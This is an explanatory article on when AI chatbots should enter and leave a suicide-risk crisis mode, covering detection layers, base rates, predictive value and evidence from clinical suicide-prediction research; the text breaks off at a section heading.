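# When a language model should enter and leave a crisis mode: calibration under very low base rates

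## What a crisis mode is and what has to be calibrated

A crisis mode is a change in how an AI chatbot, or the software around it, responds when it detects signs that a user may be at serious risk, most often of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot may soften its tone, offer a helpline number or withhold some kinds of information. A few products can also alert a parent or friend. The trigger that switches the mode on can be one sentence from the user or a score that a detector computes from the whole conversation.

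Search engines have offered helpline numbers for more than a decade. Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, pose a harder problem because people talk to them at length and come back. A search engine only has to respond to a query, but a chatbot that responds to a worrying message also has to handle the rest of the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describe general-purpose chatbots as the default form of therapy for many people in crisis and cite data indicating that up to one in eight American adolescents use chatbots for mental health support.

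Suppose a user complains about work and writes that a deadline "makes me want to die". The next forty turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply) are about a spreadsheet, a difficult colleague and the wording of an email. Then the user asks how many hours to leave between two doses of an ordinary painkiller. It is hard to say whether the remark about the deadline should change the model's answer.

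If the remark was a figure of speech, the user should get the answer a pharmacist would give, but if it was a disclosure, the painkiller question may not be ordinary. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that a request that looks ordinary can mean something else after earlier signs of distress, and that the company also wants to avoid overreacting in everyday chats. A rule in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) comes close to this case. When someone mentions emotional distress and asks for information that could be used for self-harm, such as information about medications, Claude should withhold the information and address the distress. Whether the rule applies here depends on whether a groan about a deadline counts as emotional distress, and whether it still counts forty turns later. The prompt doesn't specify either, and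 elsewhere it tells Claude to help by default unless there is a concrete, specific risk of serious harm.

### Where a crisis mode can live

A product can hold a crisis mode at several layers, and more than one of them may act on the same message.

The first layer is the model's own judgement, which developers shape in training. Anthropic rewards Claude for replies that match human raters' preferences and the company's idea of Claude's character, and in-house experts advise on sensitive conversations.

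Another layer is the standing instructions in the system prompt, a text the model receives before the conversation begins. The medication rule is one example, and it also appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Outsiders see only part of this layer. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model. It uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, and the updates do not apply to software that reaches Claude through its API.

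A classifier is a small separate model that scans conversations for one kind of content. On Claude.ai, such a classifier triggers a banner with crisis resources, and Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the banner does not come from Claude.

A router passes the message to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch was temporary and applied message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to its reasoning model for users of its free and Go plans. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that this also ended the routing of sensitive queries.

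The last layer is human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature in which a small trained team reviews a flagged situation before ChatGPT notifies an adult the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a similar review before the company contacts a teenager's parents.

One layer can be in crisis mode while another is not, so whether "the system" is in crisis mode is a separate question for each layer. In the invented case, the classifier might show a banner at the first remark while the model treats the remark as a joke. Forty turns later, the banner is gone but the first message is still in the model's context, and the medication rule may now apply for the first time.

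Saltz and Leibowicz sort the same mechanisms into three broader groups: the model, the product around it, and the company's policies on moderation and escalation. They also compare what six developers had made public by February 2026.

| Developer | Publicly documented approach, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | A suicide and self-harm classifier that brings up a crisis banner; automated audits for agreement with a user's hopeless thoughts |
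| DeepSeek | No mention of suicide or self-harm in its terms of use |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | Redirection to crisis resources, without continuing the conversation, when a prompt has a high probability of concerning self-harm |
| Meta (Llama) | A safety classifier with a suicide and self-harm category, which outside developers can enable or leave off |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Empathic validation, grounding exercises and referral to hotlines |
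| xAI (Grok) | Crisis resources, reportedly offered inconsistently |

The comparison uses public documents, so it may miss safeguards that a company has not disclosed, and Saltz and Leibowicz warn against reading it as a ranking. Most of the developers offer helplines, but they differ on what happens next. Gemini's documented approach is to end the exchange, while ChatGPT's is to continue it. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that was involving law enforcement over a user's risk of suicide.

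### The decisions inside the switch

Designers first have to define what counts as a case. Clinicians see suicide risk as a spectrum. Saltz and Leibowicz trace it from self-harm without any wish to die, through passive thoughts of being dead and active suicidal thoughts, to planning, intent, preparation and an attempt. General distress, such as a bad week produces, lies outside that range. A detector needs a cutoff, and developers choose different ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) used two definitions for its estimates. The narrower one covered explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the wider one added implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The deadline remark falls outside the narrower definition but might meet the wider one.

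Anthropic's published protocol for suicide and self-harm is even broader. Its detectors also look for users who want to help someone else in distress, and for fiction with significant themes of suicide. If a novelist sees the banner while drafting a funeral scene, that may therefore be a correct detection under Anthropic's definition, but a false positive if a case means a user in danger. Readers can't interpret an error rate unless they know which definition it uses. Anthropic's protocol mentions assessing imminent danger only for concerns raised outside automated detection, such as reports from other people.

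Developers look for signs of present risk in what people write rather than defining a case by what happens afterwards, because suicide is too hard to predict. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A conversation can also be a true emergency and still end well. Developers have to accept that some people in danger show no such signs in what they write.

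Designers also have to choose whether the system judges a message, a conversation, a series of conversations or a whole account. On its own, the painkiller question is harmless, but in the conversation it follows a remark about wanting to die, and the account might hold months of similar jokes or an earlier crisis. OpenAI has begun to carry short safety notes from one chat to another for this reason. A system that judges messages one at a time can miss signs that are spread out. Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit whose November 2025 assessment Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, found that leading chatbots missed warning signs that a teenager scattered over a long exchange. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. The two tests used different material,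 so length alone may not explain the gap.

Once the case and the unit are fixed, someone must choose how much evidence is enough to enter the mode. Anthropic tells users that it would rather offer support nobody needed than miss a person who could use it. That position is easy to defend when the response is a banner the user can dismiss with a click. It is harder to defend when the response is refusing to answer a question about a painkiller, and harder still when it is sending a message to the user's mother.

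How to respond is therefore a separate decision. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting a conversation off can amount to abandoning a person in crisis, and the studies they review suggest that chatbots tend to do this. Santos and colleagues found in 2025 that few of six prominent models consistently kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further talk as a user gave more signals of suicide risk. Clinicians also disagree about which responses are appropriate. When OpenAI had them rate model responses as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

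Asking the user is one response that could also produce evidence. Crisis hotlines use a method called Question, Persuade, Refer, in which ordinary people learn to ask directly whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves. Under Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, a Claude that suspects a crisis should instead avoid safety assessment questions, voice its concern and offer resources. That caution may have merits, but it leaves Claude more dependent on what the user volunteers. In the deadline case, one plain question at the start might have cleared up most of the doubt about the painkiller forty turns later.

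Finally, the system needs a rule for leaving crisis mode. People can move towards crisis and back towards stability within one conversation, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, and a "high-risk" label that outlasts the distress can itself cause harm. Some layers use a timer. Anthropic's banner, for example, does not reappear for about two hours after a user has seen it. This limits repetition of the banner but doesn't help the model decide how to treat the next question. The forty turns of office talk might be a sign that the user is fine, or the subject might simply not have come up.

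### Counting the errors

With a case and a unit defined, a detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The table below uses invented counts for 1,000 conversations, 50 of which involve a user truly at risk. That 5% share is the base rate, set far higher than in real traffic to keep the numbers easy to read.

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
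| Risk present | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Risk absent | 19 (false alarms) | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 931 of 950, or 98%. The 10 true cases it fails to flag are misses, and the 19 non-cases it flags are false alarms. The positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged user is really at risk, here 40 of 59, or about 68%. It drops steeply when cases are rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

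Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the detector flags a conversation on weaker evidence, some of the ten misses become hits, and some of the 931 quiet conversations become false alarms.

### Two senses of "calibrated"

Statisticians call a set of probabilities calibrated when they match observed frequencies. Suppose a detector gives each conversation a score *s* between 0 and 1, meant as the probability of risk. The scores are calibrated if, among all conversations with score *s*, the share with real risk is also *s*:

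P(risk present | score = *s*) = *s*

If a detector is calibrated, about twenty of every thousand conversations it scores at 0.02 should be true cases. If sixty are, the scores are too low, and if two are, they are too high. Calibration is hard to check when true cases are rare. Among 10,000 conversations correctly scored at 0.001, reviewers should expect only about ten true cases, so a few disputed labels would noticeably change the result.

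Engineers and clinicians also speak of calibrating an alarm, by which they mean setting its threshold. A threshold is well calibrated when it balances the harms of false alarms and missed cases, so that the system acts at the probability where acting starts to do more good than harm. This probability is the action threshold, and it differs from one response to another.

The probabilities and the threshold can fail separately. A detector with accurate probabilities will still serve people badly if its threshold is wrong, while one whose scores are all too low can work well if engineers lower the threshold to match. For example, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that some content had escaped blocking because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds. Lowering the threshold works well if the classifier underestimates all messages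 by a similar amount. If it underestimates only some kinds of message, a lower threshold catches those but adds false alarms among the rest.

Both senses apply to the painkiller question. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 500 who makes such a remark about a deadline is at serious risk. Labelled conversations could in principle show whether that probability is the same after forty turns about spreadsheets, and whether the new question raises it. But even a developer who knew the probability exactly would still have to decide whether it justifies withholding the dosing interval, by weighing the harm of withholding it against the harm of giving it.

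## Why most alarms are false when crises are rare

Tests of a detector measure its sensitivity and specificity, which describe how it treats conversations whose true status reviewers already know. Someone deciding how to respond to an alarm doesn't know the conversation's true status and needs the probability that the risk is real. Calculating that probability with Bayes' rule requires the base rate as well as the test results.

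### From accuracy to predictive value

Take a large number of conversations and call the base rate *p*. True cases make up a share *p* of the total, and the detector flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. The other 1 − *p* are non-cases. The detector flags a fraction of those equal to 1 − specificity, which statisticians call the false positive rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the true alarms divided by all the alarms:

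PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

When the base rate *p* is tiny, true alarms are rare too, but false alarms stay at nearly the full false positive rate because almost no one is in crisis. False alarms therefore outnumber true ones unless the false positive rate is about as small as *p*.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. In this form, Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

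posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), or how many times more likely the detector is to flag a true case than a non-case. The invented detector in the earlier table had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, so its likelihood ratio was 40. With a base rate of 5%, the posterior odds were 0.053 × 40, or about 2.1, which corresponds to the PPV of 68% found by counting. With a base rate of 0.15%, the prior odds are 0.0015, the posterior odds are 0.06, and the PPV is below 6%.

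### OpenAI's estimates in the formula

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The table below applies those base rates to a hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of either 99% or 99.9%.

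| Per million | Users, specificity 99% | Users, specificity 99.9% | Messages, specificity 99% | Messages, specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |
| True alarms | 1,350 | 1,350 | 450 | 450 |
| Misses | 150 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 999 | 9,995 | 1,000 |
| PPV | 12% | 57% | 4% | 31% |

At 99% specificity, the detector wrongly flags about seven users for every user it flags correctly. For messages, the ratio is about 22 to one.

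Raising the sensitivity from 90% to its maximum of 100% would add 150 true alarms per million users but raise the PPV only from 12% to 13%. Raising the specificity from 99% to 99.9% would remove almost 9,000 false alarms and raise the PPV to 57%. At a given base rate, the PPV depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Perfect sensitivity would multiply this ratio by only 1.11, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would multiply it by ten. For half of the alarms to be true, this detector would need a specificity of about 99.865% for users and 99.955% for messages.

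Sensitivity still matters because the detector misses 150 at-risk users per million, and better specificity does not help them. If a stricter threshold raised specificity to 99.9% but cut sensitivity to 50%, the PPV would be 43% and the detector would miss 750 of the 1,500 users at risk.

OpenAI describes this trade-off between precision (the PPV) and recall (the sensitivity) in a footnote to its estimates. The company writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, such a test would flag about a hundred healthy people for every sick one.

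The base rates are uncertain. OpenAI calls them initial estimates that may change materially, and says that small differences in measuring such rare events can have a large effect on the reported numbers. False positives are partly responsible, since a classifier with 99.9% specificity would flag 0.1% of users even if nobody were at risk, and an uncorrected count could therefore consist largely of errors. When PPV is low, it is nearly proportional to the base rate, so if the true share of users were 0.05%, the first detector's PPV would drop from 12% to about 4%. OpenAI also used a wider definition for messages than for users, so the choice of unit doesn't fully explain the gap between the two columns.

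Other emergencies can be even rarer. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the invented detector did equally well on those, with 99% specificity, its PPV would be about 6% for users and just under 1% for messages.

### True alarms of what?

A PPV always refers to a particular outcome. The 12% above is the chance that a flagged user's conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The chance that the user will attempt suicide is a different number, and the chance that the user will die by suicide is much smaller.

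How often an alarm is false depends on the outcome it is meant to predict. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon et al., 2018) used health records to score visits to American clinics by the risk that the patient would attempt or die by suicide in the next 90 days. Among patients of mental health specialists with scores in the top 5%, 5.4% attempted suicide in that time and 0.26% died by it. Flagging these patients would therefore predict an attempt correctly about twenty times as often as it would predict a death correctly.

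Expressed suicidal thoughts are closer to what a chatbot can observe. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. As a test for later suicide, expressed suicidal thoughts had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86%. In studies that followed people over time, for nine years on average, 1.7% of those who had expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide. The figure was 3.9% among psychiatric patients and 0.3% in other groups, which included primary-care patients, soldiers and prisoners. A chatbot detector that recognised suicidal thoughts perfectly would therefore still be a very poor predictor of death. The results varied widely between studies, so the pooled figures are only a rough guide. Suicide plans were more strongly linked to later death than unspecified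 suicidal thoughts. This supports OpenAI's choice of a narrow definition for its user estimate, but only four of the studies measured plans.

A risk can be many times higher in one group than in another and still be small in absolute terms. *Suicide risk assessment*, a review of why suicidal behaviour is hard to predict, describes a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years after they filled in a depression questionnaire. Those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm almost every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who reported none, but the absolute risks were ten in 3,000 and one in 3,000.

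The other 2,990 people should not be counted as false alarms if the alarm is meant to offer support. McHugh and colleagues regard suicidal thoughts as a sign of significant distress and say that every patient who expresses them needs a careful assessment. A gentle reply or a helpline number can be right for someone who would not have died by suicide. The PPV for death matters for responses that only an imminent death could justify, such as detaining a person against their will.

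The PPV also depends on the time window. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* tested a model built on the same kind of neural network as today's chatbots. Of the 5% of patients it ranked highest, 0.19% died by suicide within seven days of leaving hospital and 1.6% within 180 days. The PPV is lower for the first week because few deaths occur in so short a time, even though the suicide rate is highest then. In *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2020), Kessler and colleagues studied 391,018 psychiatric admissions of American veterans and found a suicide rate of between 1,100 and 1,300 per 100,000 person-years in the first week after discharge, and below 250 after six months. They therefore also calculated suicides per 100 patient-years, which allows a fairer comparison between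 windows. A chatbot developer concerned about what a user may do tonight has a shorter window than any of these.

### Why balanced test sets flatter a detector

Researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of cases and non-cases, because a random sample would contain too few cases to learn from. The base rate in such a set is 50%, so the prior odds are 1. The hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV of 99% on this set, compared with 12% among OpenAI's weekly users.

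Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, found the same problem in medical research. Many studies they reviewed used a case-control design, in which researchers choose the numbers of cases and comparison patients and so set the base rate. One by Edgcomb and colleagues covered 600 children in American emergency departments, 47% of them cases, and had a PPV of 90% and a likelihood ratio of 10.4. In the reviewed studies that followed whole groups of patients, an average of 2.1% harmed themselves within a year. At that base rate, the same likelihood ratio gives a PPV of about 18%.

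That correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the test set, which may not be true. For self-harm, the pooled sensitivity was 82% in case-control studies but only 46% in studies that followed whole groups. One likely reason is that obvious cases and clearly healthy comparison patients are easier to tell apart than the mixed population a clinic sees. A chatbot detector tested on plain statements of intent and plain small talk would have the same advantage, because the test would leave out ambiguous messages like the remark about a deadline.

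Balancing the training data can also make a model's scores too high. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found that the developers of 41 had resampled their data to make cases more common. Only one of those 41 models was adjusted to the real base rate afterward. Suppose a model trained on half cases and half non-cases gives a user a score of 0.5. At OpenAI's base rate for users, the true probability would be 0.15%, the same as the average user's. A score of 0.99 would mean about 13%. Developers can correct for this, as Kessler and colleagues did by reweighting their balanced records before they evaluated the model.

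According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built its mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such hard tests are useful for comparing one model with the next, but they do not supply the sensitivity and specificity that Bayes' rule needs.

### What medicine found

Psychiatrists met the base-rate problem when they tried to predict suicide. Alex Pokorny's *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) followed 4,800 consecutive admissions to the psychiatric service of a veterans' hospital in Houston. Staff rated the patients on a wide range of instruments, including most of those that earlier researchers had linked to suicide. According to *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017), Pokorny classed 803 men as high-risk, and 30 of them died by suicide in the next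 five years, as did 37 of the other 3,997. The high-risk label had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 3.7% and missed more than half of the deaths.

These counts imply a likelihood ratio of less than 3, so the ratings were weak evidence. Pokorny also showed that much stronger evidence would not have been enough. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) recounts his example of a hypothetical test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, applied to his unit's inpatients, whose suicide rate was 0.5% a year. Two-thirds of the positive results would be false. With a more realistic sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 90%, the PPV would be about 2%.

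Later research did not find a much better predictor. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 3,428 results from 365 studies published over fifty years. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and it had not improved over the period. But most of the studies tested risk factors one at a time and used the same few kinds, so the result is only weak evidence about how well many factors together could predict these outcomes. Franklin and colleagues therefore suggested that researchers turn to machine learning.

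Clinical scales combine several factors. Carter and colleagues pooled 70 studies of psychological scales, biological tests and statistical tools that sorted patients into high and low risk. The PPV was 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm. In the better-conducted studies, the PPV for self-harm was about 16%, which is also the share of people treated in hospital for self-harm who return within a year after harming themselves again. A high-risk label therefore added little or nothing to knowing that the patient had been treated for self-harm. The best biological test for suicide, which measures a chemical in spinal fluid, had a PPV of 21%, but an average of 17% of the patients in those small studies died by suicide, compared with about 0.5% of ordinary psychiatric inpatients in the year after discharge.

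Machine learning brought in far more data. Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), reviewed such models while large American health systems, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, were developing them. According to the summary in *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, most of the models classified at least 80% of people correctly, yet their PPV was 1% or less. Both can be true because nearly everyone a model classifies is a non-case. By OpenAI's estimate, a detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% of ChatGPT's weekly users but would miss every case.

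The comparison below covers four studies that flagged a high-risk group. The army study, also by Kessler and colleagues, followed 53,769 hospital discharges of American soldiers. Nielssen and colleagues report its results.

| Study | Share flagged | Follow-up | Flagged patients who died by suicide | Share of all suicides in the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokorny, veterans | 17% | 5 years | 3.7% | 45% |
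| Kessler and colleagues, soldiers | 5% | 12 months | 1.3% | Just over half |
| Simon and colleagues, outpatients | 5% | 90 days | 0.26% | 48% |
| Transformer model, veterans | 5% | 180 days | 1.6% | 45% |

The newer models improve on Pokorny's ratings because they catch about half of the deaths while flagging a smaller share of the patients. Their PPVs are no higher than his, partly because they predict deaths over months instead of years.

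The broadest summary comes from Spittal and colleagues, who pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. The likelihood ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9, which they judged no better than the older scales. At the base rates in the studies themselves, the PPV was 6% for suicide and 16–17% for self-harm. They also calculated what stronger algorithms would achieve in different populations over one year:

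| Outcome and population | Base rate | PPV, likelihood ratio 10 | PPV, likelihood ratio 20 | PPV, likelihood ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 20.1% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13.2% | 23.3% | 43.2% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 16.9% | 29.0% | 50.5% |
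| Self-harm after psychiatric discharge | 6.5% | 41.0% | 58.2% | 77.7% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% | 79.2% | 90.5% |

Only the first column of PPVs is near what existing algorithms can do. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate in *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* that if 1% of a population will have the outcome, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach a PPV of 10%, and 99 to reach 50%. They doubt that ratios of that size are achievable in this field. Researchers also need a lot of data, though more data alone would not solve the problem. With a 1% base rate, a study needs over 14,000 people to detect that a risk factor found in a tenth of the population doubles the risk.

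These results apply only indirectly to chatbots. The medical models use records to forecast an act that may come months later, after the patient's circumstances have changed. A chatbot's detector has to recognise what a person has just written, which is easier. A likelihood ratio of 90 or more is plausible for detecting an explicit statement, but not for a forecast. If a text detector did only as well as the medical models, with a likelihood ratio of 10, its PPV among OpenAI's weekly users would be about 1.5%.

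The medical evidence is also of poor quality. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies they reviewed to be at low risk of bias. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that only 14 of 167 models had been tested on data from outside the original study, and that developers had checked calibration for only 15. But they also identified five models that performed well on outside data, which they take as evidence against giving up on prediction.

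### What health authorities advise

Official guidance is cautious about both screening and risk scores. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that assesses preventive care, does not recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care, according to Spittal and colleagues, who cite its 2014 statement. This is a weaker position than advising doctors against screening. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. The two bodies address different populations, and the base rate is much higher in a mental health clinic than in primary care.

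In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises clinicians not to use risk tools to predict whether someone who has self-harmed will do so again, and NHS England has repeated this advice. NICE's 2011 guideline, quoted by Carter and colleagues, gave similar advice that also covered predicting suicide. Under the current guideline, from 2022, a mental health professional should carry out a psychosocial assessment after an episode of self-harm to understand why the person did it and what care they need, and should make sure they are offered that care. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that the evidence review behind the current advice on risk tools included only two studies, and that without a tool clinicians will still judge risk, but by intuition.

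The advice is about forecasting and using the forecast to decide who gets treatment. Neither NICE nor the task force advises ignoring a person who says they want to die. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of what NICE warns against would be a hidden score that predicts a user's future and determines how much help the user gets.

### Is a detector with a low PPV useless?

Some of the researchers behind these figures think risk classification should be abandoned. Pokorny concluded that it was not feasible to label up to a quarter of patients as future suicides when between 1% and 5% would die by suicide. Nielssen and colleagues recommend that services stop designing treatment around risk categories. Spittal and colleagues judge the algorithms too inaccurate for screening or choosing who gets intensive care, and they worry that a low-risk label gives false reassurance. More than half of the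 patients who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide had been labelled low-risk.

The main reply is that whether a PPV is too low depends on what the alarm triggers. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, point out that the PPV depends on the chosen threshold, and that the right threshold depends on the benefit to true cases and the harm to everyone else. Carter and colleagues, who are among the critics, accept part of this. They write that compulsory admission to hospital would need a very high PPV, but that a brief and effective treatment with few side effects might need a much lower one.

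Ross and colleagues, in an economic study that Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite, estimated how high the risk among flagged patients must be for suicide prevention to be cost-effective in American primary care. Safety planning with follow-up telephone calls would be cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, or if at least 0.07% would otherwise die by it. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%. Among the patients whom Simon and colleagues' model ranked highest, 5.4% attempted suicide and 0.26% died by it within 90 days. These rates exceed all four thresholds, although the patients were seeing mental health specialists. Spittal and colleagues answer that a cost-effective programme can still fail most of the people who need it, because over half of them fall below the threshold for being flagged.

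A flag can also concentrate risk more than the PPV alone shows. In Simon and colleagues' study, 5% of the visits accounted for 43% of the later suicide attempts. The invented chatbot detector with 99% specificity does much better, flagging about 1.1% of users and catching 90% of those at risk. A flagged user has a 12% chance of being a true case, about 80 times the average, while an unflagged user's chance is about one in 6,600. Seven of every eight alarms are still false, but a human reviewer would find far more people in danger among the flagged users than in a random sample.

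Nielssen and colleagues also object to reserving low-burden responses for high-risk patients. If a response is effective and harmless, they ask, why shouldn't low-risk patients get it too? That objection is hard to answer on a psychiatric ward. Pokorny's flagged patients were only about four times as likely to die as the unflagged ones, and there were far more unflagged patients, so a ward that gave its best care only to the high-risk group would have passed over most of the men who died. Among a million chatbot users, however, extending a response from those flagged by the invented detector to everyone would reach 150 more people at risk and about 988,500 more who are not. Some precautions can still apply to everyone, such as a rule never to give instructions for self-harm, which needs no detector.

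Low PPV rules out some responses. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a study of another health-record model, concludes that suicide predictions should not drive coercive measures such as involuntary psychiatric holds, but may usefully guide low-risk responses. It adds that some responses, such as police "wellness checks", can harm some groups more than others. Fanshawe and Fazel likewise want scores to support a clinician's decision, not make it. In that role, they argue, learning that a patient's risk is 5–10% instead of 1% can be useful because it may prompt a safety plan or draw attention to a treatable problem.

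An alarm can also lead to a second check before anything else happens. Many of the health-record models were designed this way, with a clinician assessing each patient the algorithm flags. The second check multiplies the odds again. If a reviewer's judgement had a likelihood ratio of 10 and its errors were unrelated to the detector's, a positive review would raise the 12% to about 57%. However, the errors are often related, because a dark joke that misleads a classifier can also mislead a person who reads it without context.

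Human judgement may also be weak at predicting suicide attempts. *Prediction of suicide attempts* tested clinicians on a group of patients with a high rate of attempts, 12.9% within a month. Researchers measured how often the clinicians gave a higher risk to a patient who would attempt suicide than to one who would not. Guessing would score 0.5, and the clinicians scored 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 for attempts within six. Models based on other data did slightly better. Critics of risk scores are therefore comparing them with an alternative that also makes many mistakes.

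Even if a model can flag a group at higher risk, as its defenders argue, this helps people only if the response to the flag works. The economic studies assume that it does. Testing this means comparing services that use a model with services that do not, ideally in a randomised trial. In March 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no such study for any suicide prediction model.

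## How well current detectors perform, and how anyone can tell

To work out how often a chatbot's alarms are right, a developer needs the detector's sensitivity and specificity on real conversations with that chatbot. Few such figures exist. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the evidence on young users, calls research on real-time detection of suicide risk in deployed consumer chatbots "virtually nonexistent". Most published results come from messages that researchers wrote or selected, or from conversations where a second language model plays the user. The main exception is an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, and most of the auditors work for the company that makes Ash.

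### Detectors on prepared messages

The simplest test gives a detector messages that people have already labelled. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tests a filter for eight kinds of crisis this way. For suicide, the filter had a sensitivity of 96.7%, a specificity of 97.8% and a PPV of 87.5%, with 4 misses and 17 false alarms. Those counts imply that about one test item in seven was a true case. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports a PPV of 98% for another system, but 104 of its 178 test messages were crises. If only 0.15% of the items were true cases, OpenAI's estimate for weekly users, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 6% for the first system and 4% for the second.

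Changing a detector's prompt can move it almost anywhere along the trade-off between misses and false alarms. One research team had five clinicians label 200 conversation segments from a publicly used mental health chatbot for suicide and crisis risk. The team then tested one language model with five prompts, each telling it to flag weaker signs than the last. The least sensitive prompt missed 87% of the cases and the most sensitive missed none, but false alarms rose with sensitivity. The second most sensitive prompt caught 98.9%, which would be one miss in about 90 cases, so nearly half the segments were probably cases. Because only the prompt changed, a model's miss rate is not very informative without the prompt and the false alarm rate.

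The errors in that study clustered on segments where the clinicians disagreed. Remarks like the one about the deadline often cause false alarms. *Copewell* (2026) tested a support chatbot on exaggerated expressions of frustration to see whether they would set off false alarms, and the system scored 68% on them. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compared a Llama model acting as a judge with a layer of explicit rules that clinicians had helped to write. The false crisis alarm rate was 28.4% for the judge and 48.1% for the rules. Both rates are far above the 1% or 0.1% in the earlier worked examples, though test designers choose difficult messages and most everyday traffic is easy.

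Models also differ in how readily they flag a crisis. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three leading models judged the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged 16.2% of them as crises, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. Although the models disagreed on only 6.8% of the items, Claude flagged about 50% more than GPT-5. A company that switched from GPT-5 to Claude could see its apparent crisis rate rise by that much without any change in its users.

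### ChatGPT Health's crisis banner

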